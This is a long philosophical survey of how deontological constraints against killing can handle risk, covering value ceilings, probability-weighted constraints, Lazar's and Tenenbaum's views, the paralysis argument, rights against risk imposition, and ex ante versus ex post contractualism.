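Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, agree that infinite weights are untenable and that ceilings look more promising, but they argue that a ceiling "poses myriad problems". They discuss minor ailments and inconveniences, where a ceiling is easiest to accept. An absolute constraint against killing needs a ceiling on the value of saving lives, which is much harder to accept.

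With a ceiling, people's lives count for less when there are more of them. Smith regards this as the most obvious drawback even in the case of headaches, since it means valuing different people's wellbeing differently. Under the formula above, saving one person is worth 10, but saving one more after the first hundred is worth less than 0.0003. A rescuer should therefore prefer saving a hundred people for certain (worth 99.997) to a 99.99% chance of saving a million (worth 99.99).

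One of Barrington's cases raises the same difficulty. Gary runs a charity and will save five million lives just by turning up to work. He can drive an ordinary car or pay a dollar more to drive one that removes carbon from the air, which is expected to save one more life. He should obviously pay the dollar. But if the five million lives have already brought the value of saving lives close to its upper limit, the extra life may be worth less than the dollar.

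The case of the two skiers is also a problem. Saving the first ten people has a value of 65.1, and a 4% risk of killing an innocent person has a disvalue of 40, so the marksman may shoot the first skier. Saving the second ten raises the total value only from 65.1 to 87.8, a gain of 22.7, while the second shot adds another disvalue of 40. So he must let the second ten die because he has already saved the first ten.

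He could start counting from zero again before the second shot, which would then be permissible. But this makes the value of an act depend on how he divides it up. Lee-Stronach illustrates the problem with a donor who can give $1,000 to a charity that cures headaches, either all at once or in instalments over a year. Both cure the same headaches, but if the count restarts with each payment, the instalments are worth more than the single gift. If the count never restarts, a surgeon who has saved hundreds of lives has less reason to save her next patient than a surgeon who has just qualified. Lee-Stronach rejects both extremes and looks for a principle to determine when earlier acts count, so the ceiling needs a further theory.

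### Comparing the available acts

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach requires all of these models to give a verdict on every risky act, permit some risks and forbid others, treat equivalent acts alike, and permit only the less wrongful of two acts that do equal good.

A theory that judges each act only by its own features fails because its fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable risks leads to two contradictions. The two skiers illustrate the first. The proof of this contradiction assumes that the moral weight of each feature of an act is independent of the others, and Tenenbaum and Lazar are cited as deontologists who deny this.

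The second contradiction doesn't need that assumption. Suppose someone must play Russian roulette on an innocent person, with either five or six bullets in a six-chamber revolver. The risk of killing is surely above any reasonable threshold in both cases, so the theory forbids both options. But the last condition requires the theory to permit using five bullets, since that gives the victim some chance of survival.

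A theory that compares the available acts can permit five bullets here and forbid them in almost any other situation. Some absolutists will object that such an act is never permissible. Lee-Stronach replies that it is permissible only in a very thin sense. It still wrongs the victim, and the person who does it may have reason to feel ashamed or may owe compensation.

A comparative theory that gives killing a finite disvalue still lets enough good outweigh it. Lee-Stronach shows that comparative theories with two scores and those with a ceiling avoid this and meet all the conditions. Neither needs a fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable risks. The same 5% risk can be permissible when every alternative is worse and impermissible when a better one is available.

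This refutes the claim that no absolutist theory can meet the conditions, but the conditions are weak. A theory with two scores meets the requirement to permit some risks because it lets the agent take the safest option when every option is risky. It can still forbid driving to the pharmacy whenever staying at home is slightly safer. So an absolutist theory can be consistent without permitting most of what people do every day. To permit those activities, it needs either a ceiling or a rule for ignoring small risks.

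### Good that comes from doing wrong

Lee-Stronach also offers a reason for having a ceiling, which is that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. Someone who tortures a child to make the rest of society happy can't fully justify the torture by pointing to the happiness, because happiness produced that way has little or no moral value as a defence. He finds a similar thought in Kant, who holds that the value of everything else, including happiness, depends on a good will.

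If this is right, the ceiling applies only to good that is weighed against a wrong. Saving a million people without endangering anyone keeps its full value, so the rescuer need not prefer to save a hundred instead. This view is much more attractive than one on which the millionth life never matters much.

How to treat an act that only *might* wrong someone is less clear. In his thesis, Lee-Stronach himself asked how to weigh a good when it is uncertain whether a wrong has cancelled its value. Suppose the ceiling applies only if the killing actually happens. Saving 10,000 lives at a value of 10 each is then worth 100,000 if nobody is killed, but the rescue and the killing together are worth about −900 if somebody is. A rescue with a 99% chance of killing an innocent person would have an expected value of (0.01 × 100,000) − (0.99 × 900), or 109, so it would be better than doing nothing. If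 enough lives would be saved, any risk short of certainty would be permissible, which is the lenient rule that Jackson and Smith rejected.

The alternative is to apply the ceiling to every act that has any chance of killing an innocent person. Almost every real rescue carries at least a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a bystander. If each rescue carried that risk, the rescuer who was right to take a 99.99% chance of saving a million people would have to save the hundred instead.

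## Moderate constraints and discounting by probability

A moderate can permit everyday activities that carry a small risk of killing without adopting a rule for ignoring small risks or a limit on the value of saving lives. She can count every life in full, give killing a large but finite weight, and multiply that weight by the probability of killing.

Call the weight *K*. If K is 1,000, a person may kill one innocent person only to save more than a thousand others. For an act that might kill someone, the condition is:

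lives saved > K × expected number of innocent people killed

If killing one person is justified only when it saves more than 1,000 others, and we discount by probability, then a 1% risk of killing one person is justified only when taking it saves more than ten (0.01 × 1,000).

| Chance of killing one innocent person | What justifies running it, if K = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | saving more than 1,000 people |
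| 4% | saving more than 40 |
| 1% | saving more than 10 |
| 0.1% | saving more than 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving 1 |

This view has a benefit threshold that falls in proportion to the risk, but no probability threshold, so it escapes the argument about the two skiers. At a 4% chance of innocence, the marksman may not shoot either skier, because each shot saves only ten people and would have to save more than forty. If each skier instead has a 0.5% chance of being innocent, each shot counts as five lives against ten saved, so he may fire. Shooting both counts as ten lives against twenty saved, so he may do that too, with one bullet or two. Expected deaths and lives saved both add up across acts, so two acts that each pass the test also pass it together, as long as neither changes the effects of the other.

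Discounting by probability also handles the other awkward cases. With 52 skiers who each have a 0.1% chance of being innocent, every shot counts as one life lost and saves ten, so the marksman doesn't have to stop at the fifty-first skier, as he did under Hawley's rule. The clinician has a reason to avoid Barrington's pink vaccine, because a larger risk always counts for more than a smaller one.

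### Is a heavy weight still a constraint?

Tarsney thinks that a deontologist who assigns finite values and multiplies them by probabilities gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. He also finds the resulting view less appealing than either utilitarianism or Kant's absolutism, because it sacrifices simplicity to fit some doubtful intuitions.

The weight K can pass Tarsney's own test for a constraint, though. Suppose K applies only to a killing that the agent would commit now, while killings by other people count as one death each. Then the agent will refuse to kill one person to prevent five murders, whereas a consequentialist who merely hates murder would kill the one. But she gives up the idea that the victim's claim should not be weighed at all. That is a serious loss for someone who thinks, with Kant, that a person's life has no price, but a small one for someone who thinks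 only that people deserve very strong protection.

A more practical difficulty is that the same K has to apply to the surgeon in Transplant and to people who take everyday risks. Lazar mentions people who impose a small risk of death on others by driving to the shops for chocolate. If the drive has a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone and K is 1,000, the trip has to do as much good as a one-in-10,000 chance of saving a life. A long life lasts about 30,000 days, so the chocolate would have to be worth about three days of life. If K is 10, it would have to be worth about 43 minutes, which is still a lot for chocolate but not unreasonable for a week's groceries. Moderates who want a very high weight in Transplant therefore probably need a much lower one for deaths that the agent doesn't intend.

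High weights also cause trouble when the doubt is about morality rather than the facts. Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, imagines someone who believes that a constraint may not be broken even to save a million lives. She can save ten thousand people by an act that she thinks is probably innocent, but a few morally sensitive people think a constraint forbids it, so she gives a 1% chance that they are right. If breaking the constraint is worse than losing a million lives, a 1% chance of breaking it is worse than losing ten thousand, and she has to let the ten thousand die because of a view she thinks is almost certainly wrong. With K at 1,000, the same doubt would count for only as much as ten lives. A moderate who moves closer to absolutism by raising K therefore makes her decisions depend more on remote possibilities.

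### Lazar's deontological decision theory

Lazar's theory is the most developed version of the general approach, though he does not propose a single number like K. He keeps two ideas from expected value theory. One, which he calls Ranking, is that the reasons for and against an act are comparable in strength. The other, Linear Discounting, is that a reason should count in proportion to the probability that it applies.

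He defends Ranking by considering what would follow without it. Suppose the reason not to kill an innocent person and the reason to protect a beautiful national park were incomparable, so that neither was stronger and they were not even roughly equal. Then the reason not to risk killing someone would also be incomparable with the reason to protect the park, however small the risk. If a one-in-a-million chance of killing mattered less than the park, one could raise the chance until the two mattered about equally, and the park could then be compared with a certain killing. Since almost any act might kill someone, we could make almost no choices rationally.

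Linear Discounting is harder to defend, as Lazar admits. He appeals partly to the problem of how to divide up outcomes, which arises for any rule that treats some probabilities as special. He also argues that a theorist who wants a different verdict can always get it by changing the weight of the reason rather than the probability. Since probabilities represent what the agent has evidence for and weights represent what matters, a change made for moral reasons belongs in the weights. For example, Lazar thinks that a soldier who kills an innocent person does something worse if it was very likely, when he fired, that the victim was innocent, because taking a bigger risk with someone's life shows more disrespect. In terms of K, the weight of a killing could be 1,000 when the risk was 1% and 2,000 when it was 50%. Taking a 50% risk would then require saving more than 1,000 people, rather than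 the more than 500 required if the weight stayed at 1,000.

Lazar rejects the instruction to choose the act with the highest expected value. That instruction rules out options to do less than the best, which deontologists usually think people have. For example, if two people want the last ticket to a play, the one who has it may keep it, even if the other would enjoy the play slightly more.

Raising the value of the agent's own interests would not solve the problem. Lazar shows this with three cases:

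- A trolley is heading for ten people, and a man can divert it towards two others. He may.
- One trolley is heading for ten people and another for his son, and he can stop only one of them. He may save his son.
- A trolley is heading for his son, and he can divert it towards two other people. He may not.

If there were only one scale of importance, these judgements would be inconsistent. Saving ten would matter more than not killing two, and saving his son would matter at least as much as saving ten, so saving his son would justify killing two. Lazar explains the judgements by distinguishing two kinds of strength that reasons have. A reason's *justifying* strength is its power to make an act permissible, and its *requiring* strength is its power to make it wrong not to act. Saving ten people can justify killing two. But morality can require the man to let his son die to avoid killing two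 people, though not to save ten.

Lazar offers two rules that make room for this. Under COST, a person may choose less than the expectedly best act if every better act would either demand an unreasonable sacrifice from her or be better only because it benefits her. Under the more general rule, RJ, an act is permissible if no reasons require the agent not to do it, or if the justifying and requiring reasons for it together outweigh the requiring reasons against it, with every reason weighted by its probability. Suppose K is 1,000 and someone can save eleven people by running a 1% risk of killing a bystander. RJ can permit her to save them without requiring it, if saving lives has more justifying than requiring strength.

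Many deontologists think that no number of headaches is worth a life, so that headaches don't count at all when a life is at stake. This belief does not fit well with Lazar's theory. Suppose a patient only might die. In the possible cases in which he survives without treatment, the headaches do count. Lazar's theory discounts them by probability and adds them to everything else, so enough headaches could outweigh a chance of saving a life. Lazar thinks that a more complicated account of the weight of reasons can fix this, or that deontologists could give up the belief.

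Lazar also has a practical reason for building the theory. Engineers already use probability and decision theory to design artificial agents, and he warns that without a deontological decision theory, future AI agents will all be consequentialists.

### Tenenbaum's case against multiplying

Tenenbaum agrees with Lazar that probability matters. In his example, a truck driver is permitted to cross the fields at harvest time but not during the school holidays. But he thinks this supports only the modest principle that if an act is permissible because it is likely to do some good, then an otherwise identical act that is more likely to do the same good is also permissible. This principle doesn't imply that anyone should multiply the value of an outcome by its probability.

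Tenenbaum describes a woman who could shoot an attacker but would very probably hit a bystander running into her line of fire. It would be wrong for her to shoot. She then notices that if she aimed a millimetre further east, she would still hit the attacker and would be very slightly less likely to hit the bystander. Tenenbaum finds it plausible that such a small difference can never make a wrong act permissible. But if she multiplies the constraint's weight by the probability of harm, there must be some point at which it does. A defender of multiplying can accept this and add that little changes at that point, because an act just above the threshold is only slightly harder to justify than one just below it.

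Tenenbaum's case about drowning swimmers is more troublesome. Three people are drowning in a bay to the left of a boat and three more in a bay to the right. The captain has a 97% chance of reaching the left bay in time and a 98% chance of reaching the right one. Tenenbaum thinks she may toss a coin, to give everyone a fair chance. Lazar's COST rule requires her to go right, since that is better in expectation and requires no sacrifice from her. The expected difference between the bays grows with the number of people, which makes it harder to treat 97% and 98% as roughly equal. The difference is 0.03 lives with three people in each bay and 0.2 lives with twenty, and Tenenbaum thinks she may still toss the coin with twenty. But with a thousand people in each bay, tossing the coin would save five fewer people in expectation than going right, and fairness begins to look like a poor reason for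 doing it.

Tenenbaum proposes instead that constraints govern kinds of intentional act, and that risk changes which kind of act a person is performing. His example is a theory with three rules: one ought not to kill, one may not endanger someone's life except to secure a very significant good, and one may impose trivial risks to secure small goods. Under these rules, a person may join a high-speed car chase to stop a murderer but not to get an apology from a driver who cut him off. A parent may take a child with a severe nut allergy to a public place, but may not hold a baby out of a high window to give it fresh air.

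What a person knows also partly determines which acts are available to her. If she must cook a vegetarian meal for any guest who is vegetarian, and doesn't know whether her guest is, she should find out. Inferring that the guest probably eats meat from the fact that the guest grew up in Texas would not excuse her. If a man has forgotten what he promised his wife he would buy and can't find out, he has no duty to buy yogurt just because that is most likely what he promised. He can no longer intentionally keep the promise, though he may owe her an apology.

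The approach has more difficulty with harms of different sizes. Tenenbaum imagines that he charges children $20 to pet his llama, Larry. Laura hates it when llamas spit on her, but he knows that Larry doesn't spit, so he may let her pet Larry. Then he learns that llama saliva would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. He now ought to refuse, although he has learned nothing new about Larry. Multiplying the harm by its probability explains this, since the same small chance now applies to a much greater harm. Tenenbaum has to say that when the stakes rise he no longer knows that Larry won't spit, so letting Laura near the llama becomes endangering a child for profit. Some philosophers think that knowledge depends on the stakes, but this view is disputed, and the explanation by multiplication doesn't need it.

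### Reckless acts that harm nobody

Tenenbaum's approach does better with recklessness. He describes himself as a below-average driver and a terrible shot, so someone might be more likely to die as his passenger than if he fired a few shots at them from ten metres away. Yet only the shooting endangers them in the relevant sense, even if he would do either one only to make his baby laugh.

A moderate who counts only deaths must judge the shooting the better of the two. If every shot misses, she must also judge the outcome no worse than if he had stayed at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral uncertainty lists the moral significance of risks that never lead to harm among the things that may be hard to accommodate in expected utility theory.

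The theory can be repaired along Lazar's lines, because his outcomes include the whole history of what the agent did. A reckless shot that misses can therefore have a weight of its own, *r*. If the chance of killing is *p*, the case against shooting comes to:

(*p* × K) + ((1 − *p*) × *r*)

When *p* is very small, almost all of this comes from *r*. If K is 1,000, *r* is 1 and the chance of killing is one in 100,000, the first part is 0.01 and the second is about 1. The repair works, but anyone who adopts it concedes much of what Tenenbaum wanted, since *r* depends on the kind of act and hardly at all on how likely the act is to kill. The repair also leaves open whether the person who was missed has a right against being put at risk.

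### One ride in the lift and a thousand

Tenenbaum also disagrees with the multipliers about repeated risks. Someone brings a dog to the office, knowing that one unidentified colleague has a dangerous allergy. The colleague would react only after a long time in a small space with the dog, which could happen only if the lift broke down with both of them in it. On an occasional ride, the risk is small enough to be acceptable. But if the dog's owner becomes the lift operator and rides up and down all day, bringing the dog every day is wrong, even though each ride is as safe as before.

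Tenenbaum holds that each ride is permissible but the whole series is not, and he regards this as an advantage of his view. He compares it to a careful cyclist who can reasonably ride through dangerous traffic to one concert and just as reasonably refuse to commute that way for ten years. If the risks and benefits of the rides are independent, a moderate who multiplies the weight of a harm by its probability cannot agree, because a thousand rides are then worth their risk if and only if one is.

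Tenenbaum is therefore willing to reject Huemer's principle that two rights don't make a wrong, at least for series like this one. He argues that adopting a policy is a different act from taking a ride. If the lift breaks down on an occasional ride, the owner can call it a tragic coincidence, but the lift operator can't. The multiplier can reply that if the thousandth ride isn't worth its risk, neither was the first, and that people overlook the first only because its risk is too small to notice.

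When a series does not involve a new kind of act, Tenenbaum thinks it should get the same verdict as a single act with the same total risk. If a man may not shoot at Mary with a revolver that holds several bullets, he may not shoot at her with six revolvers that hold one bullet each. Tenenbaum uses a similar thought against Aboodi and colleagues, who apply a threshold to each possible victim. Suppose that driving to a shop to buy running shoes will release a virus that moves quickly around the world until it finds and kills the one person who isn't immune at that moment. Each person's chance of dying is about one in seven billion, but someone is almost certain to die. The driver plainly may not go. The multiplier gives the same result, because one expected death counts as a thousand lives, which outweigh the benefit of new shoes.

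### What people say when the numbers change

Both sides appeal to ordinary judgements, which psychologists can test. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes a series of experiments from papers led by Arseny Ryazanov. Most earlier studies asked only about killing one person to save five, so they could not distinguish moderates from absolutists among participants who said no, or from consequentialists among those who said yes.

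In one experiment, a man called Harry can save some people from a terrorist attack by a plan that will certainly kill one or more bystanders. Participants rated on an 11-point scale, from −5 to 5, how confident they were that he should or should not carry it out. Each saw one version:

| Killed | Saved | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100 | most were confident he should not |
| 1 | 2 | about evenly split |
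| 1 | 100 | most were confident he should |

At least some participants seem to have been moderates, since a mixture of pure consequentialists and pure absolutists would have divided in the same way each time. Counting killings as especially bad outcomes would not by itself explain their answers, because the people Harry could save would otherwise be killed too.

The results fit a weight like K in another way. If K is fixed, whether killing is permissible depends on the ratio of lives saved to lives taken, not the difference between them. When the researchers kept the ratio at two to one and asked about killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20, and 100 to save 200, the average answers were nearly identical.

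But these answers suggest a very small K. Participants split evenly at a ratio of two to one, which puts K near 2 for the group as a whole, whereas philosophers who accept moderate constraints usually have catastrophes in mind. K is also unstable, since in more concrete scenarios about shooting down a missile, participants generally favoured killing four people to save five, a ratio of only 1.25. Nelkin and colleagues acknowledge the tension and attribute it to people's greater willingness to act in concrete cases. Their chapter gives no sample sizes, and several of the results come from manuscripts that were unpublished when they wrote it, so the exact location of the split is less reliable than the overall pattern.

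People at first seemed to multiply the probability of harm by the number of deaths. Participants considered whether Bob should set off a rocket that would destroy a missile heading for a group of people but might kill others. The researchers tested three ratios of expected lives saved to expected lives lost: 5, 2 and 1.25. Within each ratio, they varied the probability of harm while keeping the expected number of deaths from the rocket fixed. When five people could be saved, for example, participants responded about the same way to a 1% chance of killing 100 people as to the certain killing of one. The probability of harm also made little difference at the other two ratios.

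Three other findings do not fit linear discounting:

- People discounted uncertain rescues much more than uncertain harms. They generally favoured sacrificing four people to save five for certain, but opposed it for a 1% chance of saving 500.
- They cared where on the scale a risk started. To save two people, they were confident that Harry should raise four bystanders' chance of death from 0% to 25%, but not from 75% to 100%. Given a choice between raising it from 0% to 95% and from 95% to 100%, they had no significant preference, although the first adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second only 0.2.
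- They preferred to spread risk when they could compare plans directly. Rated separately, a rocket certain to kill one bystander and a rocket with a 25% chance of killing four got nearly identical scores. When participants had to choose, they favoured the second.

Lazar could fit some of this into his weights, for instance by treating it as especially bad to remove a person's last chance of survival, but it is hard to see what would justify a weighting of nineteen to one. Nelkin and colleagues suggest that the right against having one's risk of death raised to 100% might be more stringent than other rights of this kind, but say that deontologists have not worked out why. They don't claim that people's answers settle what is right, but the findings weaken the case for treating K × probability as a summary of common sense, since people appear to multiply in some versions of a question and not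 in others.

### The paralysis argument

A low K would also leave moderates with a problem about the remote effects of their acts. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that if harms weigh more than benefits, people ought to do as little as possible. They consider this conclusion absurd and infer that some part of ordinary deontology must be rejected.

The argument starts with a person who drives to the supermarket and slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and a difference of milliseconds can change which one fertilizes the egg. So the drive may well cause a different child to exist, who will affect the timing of other conceptions, and within a few generations many people will exist who otherwise would not have. Some of them will kill someone on the road, since the average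 American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, which means that roughly one motorist in a hundred will be involved in a fatal accident. The drive will also prevent deaths, because some dangerous drivers will never be born. The person driving to the supermarket has no reason to expect the trip to cause more deaths than it prevents, or to prevent more than it causes.

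MacAskill and Mogensen compare her to someone with a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and rolling pays $1 either way. Most deontologists would say one ought not to roll, since the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing.

Staying at home doesn't prevent harm in the distant future, but the person who stays at home only allows it. Using Lazar's method for handling uncertainty, MacAskill and Mogensen compare the two options. Suppose that either way the remote future contains 100 deaths and 100 rescues that depend on the choice:

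- If she drives, she causes both. With K at 1,000, the total is 100 − (1,000 × 100) = −99,900.
- If she stays at home, she allows both. The total is 100 − 100 = 0.

Lowering K makes the gap smaller but does not close it. With K at 2 the drive is still worse by 100 lives, and with K at 1.1 it is worse by ten lives, which are worth far more than any groceries. It also would not help if the rescues outnumbered the deaths, because she gets the same credit for rescues she allows as for rescues she causes. MacAskill and Mogensen defend this with a case in which a person can use a vial of medicine to save one patient or let someone else use it to save five. The person clearly ought to let the five be saved.

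Several replies try to show that the remote harms don't count. James Lenman suggests that people should ordinarily ignore consequences that even a conscientious agent could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen object that if "unforeseeable" means "below some fixed probability", a person could ignore a small chance of killing a million people as easily as the same chance of killing one. Another reply is that the harms result from other people's free choices. But someone who sells weapons to a murderous dictator can't excuse himself that way, even if the dictator would otherwise have bought them elsewhere. This comparison is inconclusive, since the arms dealer, unlike the shopper, knows who will use the weapons and for what.

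Another reply appeals to the length of the causal chain. On Fiona Woollard's account of doing harm, every link between act and harm must meet certain conditions, and in a chain that runs for centuries some link probably won't. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of a magician's box that contains millions of unknown mechanisms. If someone presses a button on the box and a member of the audience dies as a result, the person who pressed it has done harm, however complicated the machinery.

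Most of the early victims of an act would have existed without it, and happen to meet someone who would not have. So the act can harm them even if, as some might say, an act can't harm a person whose existence depends on it. MacAskill and Mogensen expect that it would take hundreds or thousands of years for such victims to run out.

They are less sure that staying still counts as allowing harm. If an earthquake throws a man on top of someone and he suffocates her by not moving, he has killed her. They think this case is unusual. Even if the argument doesn't require people to sit motionless, they think it probably requires something nearly as bad, such as living without plans or intentions.

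MacAskill and Mogensen favour escaping the problem by devoting one's life to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The good one aims at is then as large as the unforeseeable effects of one's actions. They accept that this would be extremely demanding, since it permits hardly anything else. It is also doubtful that this escape works for someone with a high K. A longer future will contain more deaths and injuries as well as more happy lives, and a person who helps to bring it about will have caused those harms in the same sense as the shopper. With K at 1,000, the additional benefits would have to be more than a thousand times as great as the additional harms.

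A more promising reply is that the drive leaves nobody worse off in prospect. For any particular person, now or in the future, it is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one, so nobody could reasonably have objected to it beforehand. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply because of a case adapted from Frances Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a greater number of patients inside. The ambulance would make everyone in the town safer, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong to buy it.

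Not everyone will share that judgement, and the cases differ. At some point the ambulance will drive at a particular pedestrian and eliminate that person's chance of survival, and the town installs it knowing this. The shopper's drive never reaches such a point, and nobody can at any time identify a person whose risk of death it has raised. If the constraint against harming protects people from having their risks raised, rather than from every death that would not otherwise have happened, it permits her trip.

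## Whether imposing a risk is itself a wrong

A constraint against raising people's risks differs from a constraint against harming them, because someone can break the first without hurting anyone. Suppose a man finds his neighbour asleep, loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at her head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she never learns what happened. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, argues that the man has violated her rights, not merely acted wrongly. No amount of pleasure could have justified what he did. She or a passer-by could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him severely even though she is unhurt.

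It is not obvious which right he violated. One answer is that he did harm her. Placani, in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that intentionally imposing a risk on someone who has not consented can both wrong and harm that person. Rowe (2021), in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, points out a problem with this view. Tort law requires compensation only for a foreseeable loss or harm, so if a risk is itself a harm, many more acts would call for compensation. A simpler answer is that people have a right that others not expose them to a *risk* of harm, as well as a right that others not harm them.

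### Toast and revolvers

If people had a right against being put at risk, nearly everyone would infringe it every day. Drivers, for example, put pedestrians at risk. In Smith's example, a man puts bread in his toaster, which might start a fire that kills his neighbour. The chance of this is perhaps one in billions. It is still a risk to her, but she plainly has no right against his making toast.

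David McCarthy accepts that making toast infringes the neighbour's right, but denies that this makes it wrong. People may sometimes infringe a right, as when someone who will otherwise die has no time to ask before taking a drug from another person's stockpile. On McCarthy's view, the man may make toast because his reasons for doing so outweigh such a small burden on his neighbour. Critics object that if preferring toast to bread is enough to override a right, the right gives hardly any protection, and infringing it starts to look like one more disadvantage to weigh against the benefits.

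The alternative is a right against high risks only, defined by a probability threshold for each potential victim. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, takes up an objection that Nozick made to such limits. Traditional theories of rights hold that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, and a theory that sets no minimum size for a harm has no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability. Hansson grants that a small chance of a large harm differs from a small harm, but he thinks any limit would have to come from outside the theory of rights.

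Even if a theory of rights could supply a limit, low-risk Russian roulette could fall below it and still be wrong. Suppose people have a right only against risks above one in 500,000. The man now has 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, with a single bullet in one of them. He picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chance that he kills her is one in 600,000, which is below the limit, so on this view he infringes no right. Yet it is wrong for him to do this for fun, and she may use force to stop him. Lowering the limit doesn't help, because he can add more revolvers. With a billion of them, the chance is one in six billion, which may be lower than the risk from the toaster.

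The limit also makes it look better to spread a danger around, as in Huemer's case of the soldier and the missile. In McCarthy's example, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exposed to a harmful dose. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. With the limit at one in 500,000, using the pond infringes a right and using the river doesn't. But if the risks are independent, using the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

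### What the risk is for

If low-risk Russian roulette and making toast can carry the same probability of death, something other than probability must explain why only making toast is acceptable. Judith Jarvis Thomson and McCarthy appeal to the agent's purpose. Endangering someone is the point of Russian roulette, whereas a man making toast foresees the danger without intending it.

Smith replies by imagining a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers him a slice of toast if he will play low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He wants only the toast and may even regret endangering her, but what he does is hardly better than shooting at her for fun. Smith also imagines a man who turns on his toaster only to put his neighbour at a tiny risk. This is spiteful, but Smith thinks it is plausibly permissible, and the neighbour certainly may not knock him out or break his fingers to prevent it.

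Nozick suggested that driving and mining differ from roulette because they have value for society, or because they are a normal and important part of people's lives. But making toast would be no worse in a country with few toasters, and an entrenched custom can be vile. In Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", villagers draw lots every year and stone the person chosen to death.

Smith's answer uses his normic account of risk. A fatal toaster fire would need a special explanation, but firing the loaded chamber would not, however many revolvers there were, just as picking the poisoned pill would not. Smith therefore proposes that people have a right only against risks that are high in the normic sense, and suggests that this may have to do with responsibility. The man would be fully responsible for shooting his neighbour with the one loaded revolver in a billion, but not for a death caused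 by faulty wiring that started a fire when he made toast.

As with Huemer's million convictions, though, a harm can be abnormal for each person and still likely to happen to someone. If high fences and trespass laws kept people away from the river, Smith's right would forbid using the pond but not the river, even if so many people lived downstream that the chance of harming at least one was still 63%. He answers that people who think the river is always worse should stop trying to derive this from individual rights alone. That may be correct about rights, but then some other part of morality must account for the greater danger.

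A plainer difference between the man with the working toaster and the man with the broken one is whether breakfast requires the risk. Nobody can run a toaster without some risk of fire, but the person offering the toast could have handed it over without involving a revolver. The man with the broken toaster therefore has no justification to offer his neighbour. This fits Rahul Kumar's view, described by Rowe, that one person wrongs another by failing to treat her as someone to whom he owes a justification. It would also explain why adding revolvers makes the act less dangerous without making it acceptable. It doesn't explain every case, though. The man who runs his toaster out of spite has no justification either, yet Smith is right that his neighbour may not break his fingers.

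### A fair system of risks

Hansson focuses on whether a risk can be justified to the person exposed to it. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions, asks when that right is overridden, and reaches his answer by correcting a series of simpler rules.

The first rule permits a risk whenever the benefit outweighs it, whoever gets the benefit. Hansson rejects it because it allows some people to exploit others. He describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending in the repairman minimizes expected deaths, with 0.9 rather than ten. Hansson thinks that a rational person may refuse to send him, to avoid treating him unfairly. Many people will find this hard to accept because releasing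 the gas adds about nine expected deaths, but they may still agree that the repairman has a complaint that isn't captured by comparing expected deaths.

The opposite rule would permit a risk only if the person exposed gets a greater benefit from it herself. This would end traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the drivers who pass her. So Hansson lets people trade risks. The pedestrian tolerates other people's driving, and they tolerate hers. The risks traded can differ. Someone may live beside a factory whose product he never uses, but use the product of a distant factory whose neighbours use what the factory near him makes.

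A system of such trades could still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other class lives in safety and gets most of the benefits. His final rule therefore permits exposing a person to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits her.

This rule gives the right verdict in the revolver cases. Toasters belong to a system in which almost everyone accepts small household risks in return for household comforts. Nobody would benefit from a practice of shooting at sleeping neighbours, even if it were traditional.

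Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and what it allows depends heavily on how broadly one defines "the system". An Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies gets nothing from aviation, so if aviation is a system of its own, the rule forbids it. If the system includes everything his society does, he may benefit from its roads and medicines, and the rule may allow aviation. But under that broad definition, almost any single danger would meet the requirement that people benefit from the system, because most people are better off in society than outside it. The rule would then rely almost entirely on its fairness requirement to exclude dangers, and Hansson does not say how to measure fairness.

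### Prospects beforehand or outcomes afterwards

The rule also leaves open when to ask whether a system works to someone's advantage. A woman who dies in a traffic accident at twenty may have had good prospects under a system that allowed driving, but the system did not turn out to her advantage. This question has divided *contractualists*, who hold that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In T. M. Scanlon's version, people may object to a principle only on behalf of a single person, and the strongest objection wins. Killing one person to spare ten million people slight discomfort is therefore wrong, because the small complaints don't add up.

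*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) presents Johann Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Effect | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but paralyses one leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
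| 3 | Saves 999,000 children unharmed but fails for 1,000 known children | Certain death | Death |

*Ex ante* contractualists judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. They choose the second vaccine, because a 0.1% chance of death gives a child a weaker complaint than a paralysed leg does. *Ex post* contractualists judge a policy by how people end up. They choose the first vaccine, because the second will almost certainly leave some child dead, and that child's complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about a paralysed leg.

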